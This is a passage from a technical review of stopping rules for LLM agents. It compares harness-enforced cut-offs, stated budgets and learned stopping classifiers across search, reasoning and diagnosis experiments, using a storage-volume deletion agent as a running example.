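| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3% / −0.16 | 26.9% / −0.19 | 42.3% / −0.32 | 51.7% / +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 32.8% / −0.18 | 31.2% / −0.10 | 46.4% / −0.20 | 58.1% / 0.00 |
| Permission and the five-result rule in words | 20.6% / −0.31 | 26.7% / +0.09 | 43.9% / −0.18 | 52.6% / +0.08 |
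| Stated budget and a price per call | 32.6% / −0.18 | 31.7% / −0.17 | 45.8% / −0.19 | 57.5% / +0.09 |
| A visible count of useless results | 36.0% / −0.24 | 26.6% / −0.14 | 42.6% / −0.15 | not tested |
| Five-result rule enforced by the harness | 23.7% / +0.33 | 32.8% / +0.37 | 47.4% / +0.33 | 57.2% / +0.33 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5% / +0.21 | 33.7% / +0.27 | 47.8% / +0.20 | 57.8% / +0.19 |

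Under the enforced rule, the harness withdrew the search tools after the agent had judged five consecutive results useless, so the agent could only answer. The positive contrasts in those rows therefore confirm only that the harness worked as designed, and success rates are the test of whether the rule helped.

Enforcement raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in these four models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 2.4 points in Search-R1. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 2.2 points, but the researchers tested it on only 100 questions and the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.051).

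However, stating the budget worked as well as enforcement or better. It beat enforcement by 9.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and the difference was not significant for the other three models in the table. Qwen2.5-7B's main fault was answering too early. Stating the deadline made it more likely to keep searching, whereas the enforced rule could only make it stop. Combining the two worked best for that model because it addressed both early and late stopping.

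The drawback of a stated budget is that the smaller models tended to use all of it. When a tool failed and never recovered, 51 to 79 per cent of their answers came at the last possible action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved Llama's typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and raised its calls per question from 7.0 to 14.4, but its accuracy did not improve. With the enforced rule, Llama typically answered at the sixth action under either budget.

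None of the other instructions reliably made the agents stop on the evidence:

- Permission to answer from memory barely changed two of the small models. It made Qwen3-8B answer too hastily. When the tool recovered after three failures, the model had already answered 55 per cent of the questions before seeing a real result.
- With the rule written into their instructions, only Llama and Qwen3-32B followed it at all, and only partly.
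- A price of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, left the small models still waiting for the deadline.
- The visible count improved Qwen2.5-7B's success considerably, but its decisions to stop didn't follow the count.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception to the case for enforcement. On 200 questions, it was right on 51.8 per cent with the basic instructions, 56.1 per cent with the rule in words, 61.1 per cent with the rule enforced and 66.3 per cent with the price stated. The comparison slightly favours stating the price, because the researchers had fixed some formatting problems before those runs that had spoiled a few per cent of the earlier ones. With the price stated, the model answered almost every question, whatever it had found. That is a good policy when a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, as in this test, but it would be dangerous for an agent with a delete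 command.

Allowing a model to reason at length had a similar effect. When the tool never recovered, Qwen3-32B answered 97 per cent of the questions with extended reasoning and 11 per cent without it. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47 per cent of the questions before seeing any real result. Training an agent to search didn't solve the problem either. When the tool never recovered, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and used its entire search budget on 45 per cent. It was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failures.

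Agents may persist with a failing tool because they have no alternative. To test this, the researchers added a working backup search, described as slower and more expensive. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on 95 per cent of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73 per cent and Llama on only 17 per cent.

To test how much of the benefit of enforcement comes from stopping at the right time, Zhang and colleagues had the harness act on random "useless" signals that were as frequent as the model's own. In the three smallest models, the real judgments did only 1.1 to 2.9 points better than the random signals. For Qwen2.5-7B, random signals produced about three quarters of the gain from enforcement.

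Enforcement also adds three to five model calls per question, since it requires a judgment after every result. If each call used as many resources as a search, stating the budget would be the better choice. A harness can avoid most of these calls by scanning the agent's reasoning for remarks that a result was no help. A simple keyword program did this for three of the four models in the table, with success rates within one point of the original rule's. Another program, which only measured how many of the question's words appeared in the result, did about as well as the models' judgments.

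The main results held up on 300 new questions. On a fact-checking task, enforcement raised success by 12.9 to 20.1 points, but a guess was right half the time, so making an agent answer was bound to help more there. The researchers also made the failures harder to spot by returning paragraphs that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. The agents still judged 84 to 97 per cent of these useless, and after five in a row they answered 2 to 23 per cent of questions.

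### When the cut-off comes too early

Zhang and colleagues chose a cut-off of five failures because it worked best on 100 practice questions. It suited their main test, in which a tool that had failed four times in a row never recovered. When they made the tool recover after five failures instead, the harness withdrew it just before it would have started working. With the rule, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0 to 19.7 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7 to 29.0 per cent. The two other models showed no detectable loss, but they had rarely made good use of the recovered tool anyway.

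ImpasseBench depends on a similar choice. Its temporary outage lasted exactly two calls, so Chen and colleagues could treat three connection errors in a row as enough evidence of a lasting outage. But an agent in a real company doesn't know how long its outages last.

A developer can estimate a suitable cut-off from past failures. Let d be the share of sources that are permanently broken, and u the probability that a working source returns a useless result. If a broken source always returns useless results, and a working source's results are independent, then after n useless results in a row

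$$\text{odds that the source is broken} = \frac{d}{1-d} \times \frac{1}{u^n}$$

Suppose u, the chance that a working source returns a useless result, is one half, so each useless result doubles the odds that the source is broken. If half of all sources are broken, five useless results bring the odds to 32 to 1, or 97 per cent. If only one source in ten is broken, the same five results bring them to 32 to 9, or 78 per cent, and the agent needs eight useless results to be at least 95 per cent sure.

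The formula doesn't cover temporary outages, when every call fails. Ten failed calls in one minute may then be little better evidence than one, and a single retry an hour later could be more informative than all ten. A harness can allow for this by suspending a failing source for a while instead of removing it for the rest of the run.

The harness also has to set what the agent may do after it stops searching. Zhang and colleagues could safely make their agents answer at that point. The storage agent is different because it might delete a volume, and five useless results from a broken log are no evidence that the volume is unused. The harness should therefore block the delete command as well as further queries to the failing log, but still let the agent try another source, ask the owner or report that it couldn't find out whether the volume is in use.

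## Learned stopping compared with fixed rules

A fixed rule is one that a person writes in advance, even if its cut-off is based on past failures. With learned stopping, a model or classifier trained on examples or rewards decides when to stop. Crude fixed rules, such as "stop after 500 tokens", treat every case alike, but others, such as Wald's test, respond to each report. Most of the experiments below compare a learned rule with a crude fixed one, so they don't show how it would perform against a fixed rule that weighs evidence.

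### Three ways to learn when to stop

The simplest method is imitation. A developer collects past runs, marks where the agent should have stopped, and trains a model to make the same decisions.

Another method is reinforcement learning with a penalty for each step. The agent makes its own decisions during training and receives a score at the end of each run. If the storage agent were scored using the earlier losses, with 0.05 for each check, and learned perfectly, it would arrive at the best rule found earlier without being told how reliable the checks are.

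An agent would need many runs to learn the best rule from experience, because the worst mistake, deleting a volume that is in use, is rare. The best rule requires a lead of five clear reports. It deletes one in 1,365 in-use volumes, and its average loss is 0.349 per volume. A rule that requires a lead of four deletes one in 341, and its average loss is 0.426. Each wrong deletion adds so much loss that the averages are very noisy, and the agent would need roughly 12,000 runs with each rule to tell them apart reliably.

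Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, trained a network to estimate the value of stopping and of continuing. They let a question-answering system search up to its limit on every training question, then had it answer from each point along the way. With rₜ as the average quality of the answers after t searches, the longest-range training targets are

$$Q(\text{stop}) = r_t, \qquad Q(\text{continue}) = \max_{k>t} r_k$$

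The second target covers every later point, so it avoids the mistake of looking only one step ahead. But it picks the best later point with hindsight, which makes continuing look too attractive. That bias should shrink as training relies more on the network's own predictions. The targets include no penalty for searching, so the network learns to stop only when further documents would make the answer worse. Park and colleagues report that the method beat both fixed numbers of searches and prompted stopping on three sets of multi-step questions.

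The third method leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate classifier to watch the run and decide when to end it.

### Training on near-identical pairs

Good stopping points often come late in recorded runs, so a model trained to imitate those runs can match many of them by stopping whenever the record is long, whatever it contains. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses training examples designed to prevent this.

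Their main experiment was on medical diagnosis. GPT-4o simulated conversations between doctors and patients for 1,233 problems. After each question and answer, the researchers measured how often Llama 3.1 8B could make the right diagnosis from the conversation so far. They then built the training examples in four steps:

1. They found a question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "stop".
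2. They copied the conversation but replaced the last question and answer with another that left the success rate below 30 per cent. They labelled this version "continue".
3. They had GPT-4o write a reason for each decision.
4. They trained a model on both versions, with the reasons.

Both conversations contain the same number of questions, so that number can't be the reason only one is labelled "stop". For the storage agent, a pair might be two logs that differ only in the last entry, where the owner either confirms that nobody needs the volume or says which region it is in.

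The trained model was Qwen2.5-3B, which is small and old. Liu and colleagues compared its success rate with the rate from asking a fixed number of questions, set to the model's own average. On 100 problems similar to the training ones, CaRT beat the fixed number. The untrained model and a model trained by plain imitation roughly matched the fixed number. On 200 unfamiliar dermatology problems, CaRT kept a smaller advantage, but the other two did worse than the fixed number. In three conversations that the researchers examined closely, the imitation model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew, regardless of its content. That habit would explain why the imitation model did no better than a fixed number of questions, though three conversations are little evidence.

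The value of the written reasons is less clear. The researchers tested whether models could classify 102 conversations, paired so that one had the decisive exchange and the other did not. The untrained model was right 57 per cent of the time, a model trained on pairs without reasons 85 per cent, and the full version, with reasons, only 66 per cent. Reasons improved stopping in the main experiment, but by less than the pairs did. In a second experiment, the method helped Qwen3-1.7B stop reasoning at better points on competition mathematics.

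CaRT's medical examples all have a dramatic turning point, which many investigations lack. No storage check would count as such a turning point, because a single clear report raises the probability that the volume is unused by at most 33 percentage points.

### When a better classifier stops worse

Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, trained a classifier to monitor Search-R1, the search-trained agent that, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, had not learned to base its stopping on the evidence. On 200 questions, Search-R1 made 27 per cent of its searches when it could already have answered correctly. Its own learned stopping was only slightly better than a fixed number of searches. It answered 46.5 per cent of questions correctly using an average of 2.6 searches, while fixed budgets of two, three and four searches gave 43, 46 and 47 per cent.

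An early version of the classifier labelled each point in a run as sufficient or insufficient. It ranked the points better than the untrained model did, but when it controlled stopping, accuracy fell from 36.5 to 31.5 per cent. A run ends the first time the classifier labels a point sufficient, so one wrong "sufficient" label can end it too early. Repeated testing has the same problem. When Luo trained the classifier to list the missing information as well, accuracy rose to 35.5 per cent.

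The final classifier was Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, trained on 3,009 points from 900 questions. Luo set its threshold so that at least 90 per cent of its decisions to stop were right on a validation set, but it made only 11 such decisions there, ten of them correct. On 800 new questions, it reduced searches by 3.7 per cent and accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. It ended 69 runs early, 27 of them before the agent could give the right answer, although only six questions went from right to wrong. Across all the points it judged, only 62 per cent of its "stop" decisions were right.

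### A token budget against a learned rule

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It studies when a model should stop reasoning and answer, not when an agent should stop using tools. The model receives no new evidence as it keeps reasoning.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to calculate a person's age in ten years' time, and the correct answer was 109. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at intervals to get a provisional answer, which was 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384 and 109 after 512. The model then generated another 548 tokens, and its answer stayed the same.

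The fixed rule stops the model after the same number of tokens on every question. The learned rule, LearnStop, interrupts the model at up to 14 points. At each point, a simple classifier decides whether to stop, using eight features such as the model's confidence, whether its answer has changed, and how often words like "wait" appear in its reasoning. Both rules had to lose no more than 5 per cent of questions. A question counts as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with full reasoning but gets it wrong when stopped early.

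Dong and colleagues tested 15 pairs of models and tasks, using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All four are open-weight, and newer models have superseded them. On average, the fixed budget saved 20.5 per cent of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7 per cent. The results varied widely across pairs, as these five show. Each cell gives the tokens saved by the fixed budget, then by the learned rule.

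| Task and model | At most 5% of questions lost | At most 20% lost |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), Qwen3-32B | 33.6% / 50.6% | 59.4% / 72.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% / 19.2% | 70.6% / 72.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), Qwen3-32B | 4.7% / 19.2% | 55.0% / 51.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Qwen3-8B | 18.7% / 29.1% | 70.8% / 69.9% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.5% / 8.2% | 17.7% / 28.6% |

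At the 5 per cent limit, the learned rule led by 17.0 points on the first pair and trailed by 14.3 on the second (before rounding). In 8 of the 15 pairs, the better choice changed at least once as the limit rose from 5 to 20 per cent.

The fixed budget did well on MMLU-Pro largely because the models got some questions wrong even with full reasoning, so stopping early on those questions couldn't lower accuracy. The learned rule did well where some answers settled early and others late, because a single budget long enough for the late ones spends unnecessary reasoning on the early ones.

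The learned rule's training target matters for the same reason. Dong and colleagues trained the rule to predict whether stopping would make the model miss a question it would otherwise get right. When they instead trained it to predict whether the provisional answer was correct, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less on mathematics with the Qwen3 models. A rule trained to predict correctness tends to keep going on questions the model will never solve.

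Rules based on a single signal, such as high confidence or an unchanged answer, did worse. Even the best of four such rules, chosen separately for each task, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 pairs. The learned rule also depends on cheap interruptions. If a service charges a quarter of the output price for rereading the earlier text, the fixed budget is better in all 15 pairs.

### Certifying a rule by testing it

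Dong and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to hold both rules to the same limit. The method certifies a finished rule based on its performance on a set of calibration questions, regardless of how the rule works or where it came from.

Let α be the largest share of questions that the rule may lose. The method starts from the hypothesis that the rule is unsafe, meaning that it loses more than α. If the rule loses k of n calibration questions, the p-value is the probability of losing so few when the true share is exactly α:

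$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The method certifies a rule if its p-value is at most 0.05. With a limit of 5 per cent and 200 calibration questions, a rule passes if it loses four or fewer. A rule with no losses needs at least 59 questions to pass. The threshold in Luo's experiment would have failed a test of this kind, because one mistake in 11 decisions gives a p-value of about 0.70 for the hypothesis that more than 10 per cent are wrong.

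A developer usually wants to test many thresholds, which normally raises the chance of a false pass. Learn-then-Test avoids this by testing them in a preset order, from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The developer can then use the least cautious certified threshold, which lets the agent act soonest. To compare a learned rule with a fixed one, the developer splits the 5 per cent error allowance between the two sequences.

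This kind of certification is difficult when the limit is very low. To certify that the storage agent deletes at most one in-use volume in 1,000, a developer would need to test it on 2,995 in-use volumes without a wrong deletion. Even the best rule from earlier, which wrongly deletes one in-use volume in 1,365, would pass that test only 11 per cent of the time. For rare disasters, a developer has to rely more on calculation and on safeguards such as backups.

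### Moving a rule to a new task

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by applying each certified rule to a different task with the same model. The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5 per cent limit in 18 of 44 transfers. In their worst cases, they lost 50.8 and 45.0 per cent of questions respectively.

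Most failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning. Qwen3-8B uses about 1,460 reasoning tokens on an average GSM8K problem and 4,310 on one from MATH-500, a harder set. Rules certified on GSM8K lost more than a fifth of the questions on MATH-500. Moving to a task with shorter reasoning rarely broke the limit, but it wasted much of the possible saving.

The learned rule failed just as often as fixed rules when applied to a new task, even though it responds to each question. Its classifier had learned what a settled answer looks like on one task, and its threshold was only as strict as that task required. When the researchers recalibrated the rules on each new task, the average loss stayed below the limit in all 44 transfers.

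A developer may not notice that a rule has stopped working, because an answer that is wrong due to early stopping looks like any other. To check, the developer has to let the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right but would have gotten wrong under the rule.

### What each kind of rule does well

The main advantage of a fixed rule is that people can inspect it. A developer could calculate in advance that the rule for the storage volume would delete half of the volumes that an accounting job reads once a month. If the rule were inside a trained model, the developer would learn this only by thinking to test the model on such volumes. After a wrong deletion, an auditor can also check whether a fixed rule was badly designed or received false reports.

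A fixed rule also stays the same when a company replaces its model, whereas a model's learned stopping habit may change each time it is retrained. But a fixed rule can fail when the conditions it was designed for change. The fixed budgets failed on new tasks, and the enforced five-result rule failed when the search tool took longer to recover.

A token budget doesn't depend on the case at hand, which is the usual objection to fixed rules. The objection is only partly true of a rule like Wald's, which depends on evidence, but only the kinds its author included. If the owner has left a note saying "keep until the audit", a rule that counts clear reports wouldn't account for it, though a trained model given the whole record might.

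Learned rules can also account for differences that are hard to write down. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tools to give an agent before it starts work, when the tools differ in cost and another system has ranked them by relevance. It compares a learned rule with a carefully tuned threshold on relevance per unit of cost. The threshold was competitive when tool costs were low relative to the value of the task, but the learned rule did better when they were high. In live runs on a customer-service benchmark, the learned rule gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with about the same success. Because the choice is made before any tool has run, the study tests how well a rule weighs costs but not how well it judges results.

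Learned rules need data from the same kind of task, and sometimes a lot of it. Dong and colleagues retrained LearnStop on only 50 questions in the seven pairs where it had done better than a fixed budget. It kept at least three quarters of its advantage in two pairs and less than half in four. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, a company can collect enough data and compare the learned rule with a fixed budget. This is harder for deleting storage volumes, because the most important examples are wrong deletions, which companies try to avoid.

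### Combining learned and fixed rules

The simplest combination is to prepare both kinds of rule and use calibration data to choose between them. When Dong and colleagues did this, the average saving was 23.7 per cent, slightly more than either kind achieved alone. The saving was at most 4.0 percentage points below that of the better rule, except on one task with only 99 calibration questions, where it was 11.6 points below. Adding a hard cap to the learned rule worked less well, saving on average 5.5 points less than the better of the two separate rules. Certification was harder because the permitted error had to be divided among several possible caps.

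A fixed rule can also be used to train a model to decide when to stop searching. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small and old models. During training, a controller scored how new and useful each search result was. If the scores stayed low for several searches, the controller sent the model a message to stop. If the model tried to answer while the results were still useful and it was not yet confident of the correct answer, the controller sent a message to search once more. The researchers gradually removed these messages, so the finished model decided without them.

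Across seven question sets, the larger model was 9.4 points more accurate than Search-R1 trained from the same starting model, and 4.7 points more accurate than the best version of Search-R1. Stopping explains only part of the gain. When Xiong and colleagues removed the stop and continue messages from the smaller model's training, its accuracy fell by three to four points. It fell by five to six when they removed a separate control over how much of each document the model read. The controller is present only during training, so this method improves the model's behavior but doesn't enforce anything while the model is in use.

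Other combinations require two judgments to agree before a run can end. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, tested three stopping methods with agents in simulated environments. The first told the agent that it could exit, the second asked another copy of the model after every step whether to stop, and the third required both the agent and the copy to favour stopping. These methods used prompts without training, but the same arrangement would work with a trained classifier. The table gives the success rate and average number of steps on 134 household tasks for four models, all since superseded by newer ones.

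| Model | No early exit | Exit instruction | Separate verifier | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% / 33.4 | 14.2% / 15.9 | 20.9% / 9.6 | 21.6% / 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% / 19.0 | 61.2% / 13.8 | 70.2% / 13.4 | 80.6% / 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9% / 34.8 | 14.9% / 23.9 | 11.2% / 24.9 | 17.2% / 32.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% / 25.9 | 31.3% / 17.4 | 57.5% / 20.5 | 57.5% / 25.7 |

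Requiring the judges to agree before stopping preserved most of the success but usually lost much of the saving from stopping early. It helped most where one judge was poor. On navigation tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time without early exit, 16.1 per cent with the verifier alone, and 46.4 per cent when agreement was required. The small improvements over no early exit could be due to chance or to the changed instructions.

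*CHILL-Harness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned rule with an explicit evidence check. The harness ends a run only if a trained classifier predicts that the task is complete and a separate verifier finds evidence that it is. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on GAIA, a set of research tasks, the system succeeded on 71.3 per cent of tasks and used 28 per cent fewer tokens than the competitor that used the fewest. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it used 13 per cent fewer on software repairs and 23 per cent fewer on command-line tasks, with success rates close to the best. However, the stopping rule's contribution is unknown, because the harness also changes how the agent plans and corrects its work, and Fu and colleagues separately tested only the amount of planning.

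### The comparison with minimum evidence requirements

None of these studies compared a learned rule with a minimum evidence requirement on the same agent. CaRT compared learned stopping with a fixed number of questions, and LearnStop compared it with a token budget. Liu didn't compare Evidence-Carrying Termination with a classifier trained to recognise when a task is complete, and Roh and Han didn't compare their claim-coverage rule with a trained stopping rule. Roh and Han point out that agents trained with rewards still search too much or too little, so trained agents may also need minimum evidence requirements.

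A useful experiment would test one agent with four ways of deciding when to stop: its own judgment, a learned rule, a minimum evidence requirement, and the learned rule combined with that requirement. It would include unfamiliar kinds of cases, where learned rules tend to fail, and cases where the list of required evidence omits something important. Unlike most of the question-answering tests, it would also need to include actions that do more harm than waiting.

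If the storage agent runs the same checks in every condition, requiring both rules to approve a deletion can't cause more wrong deletions than using the safer rule alone. The experiment would still have to measure how many wrong deletions the combination prevents, how many unused volumes it leaves undeleted, and how many extra checks and questions to the owner it adds.
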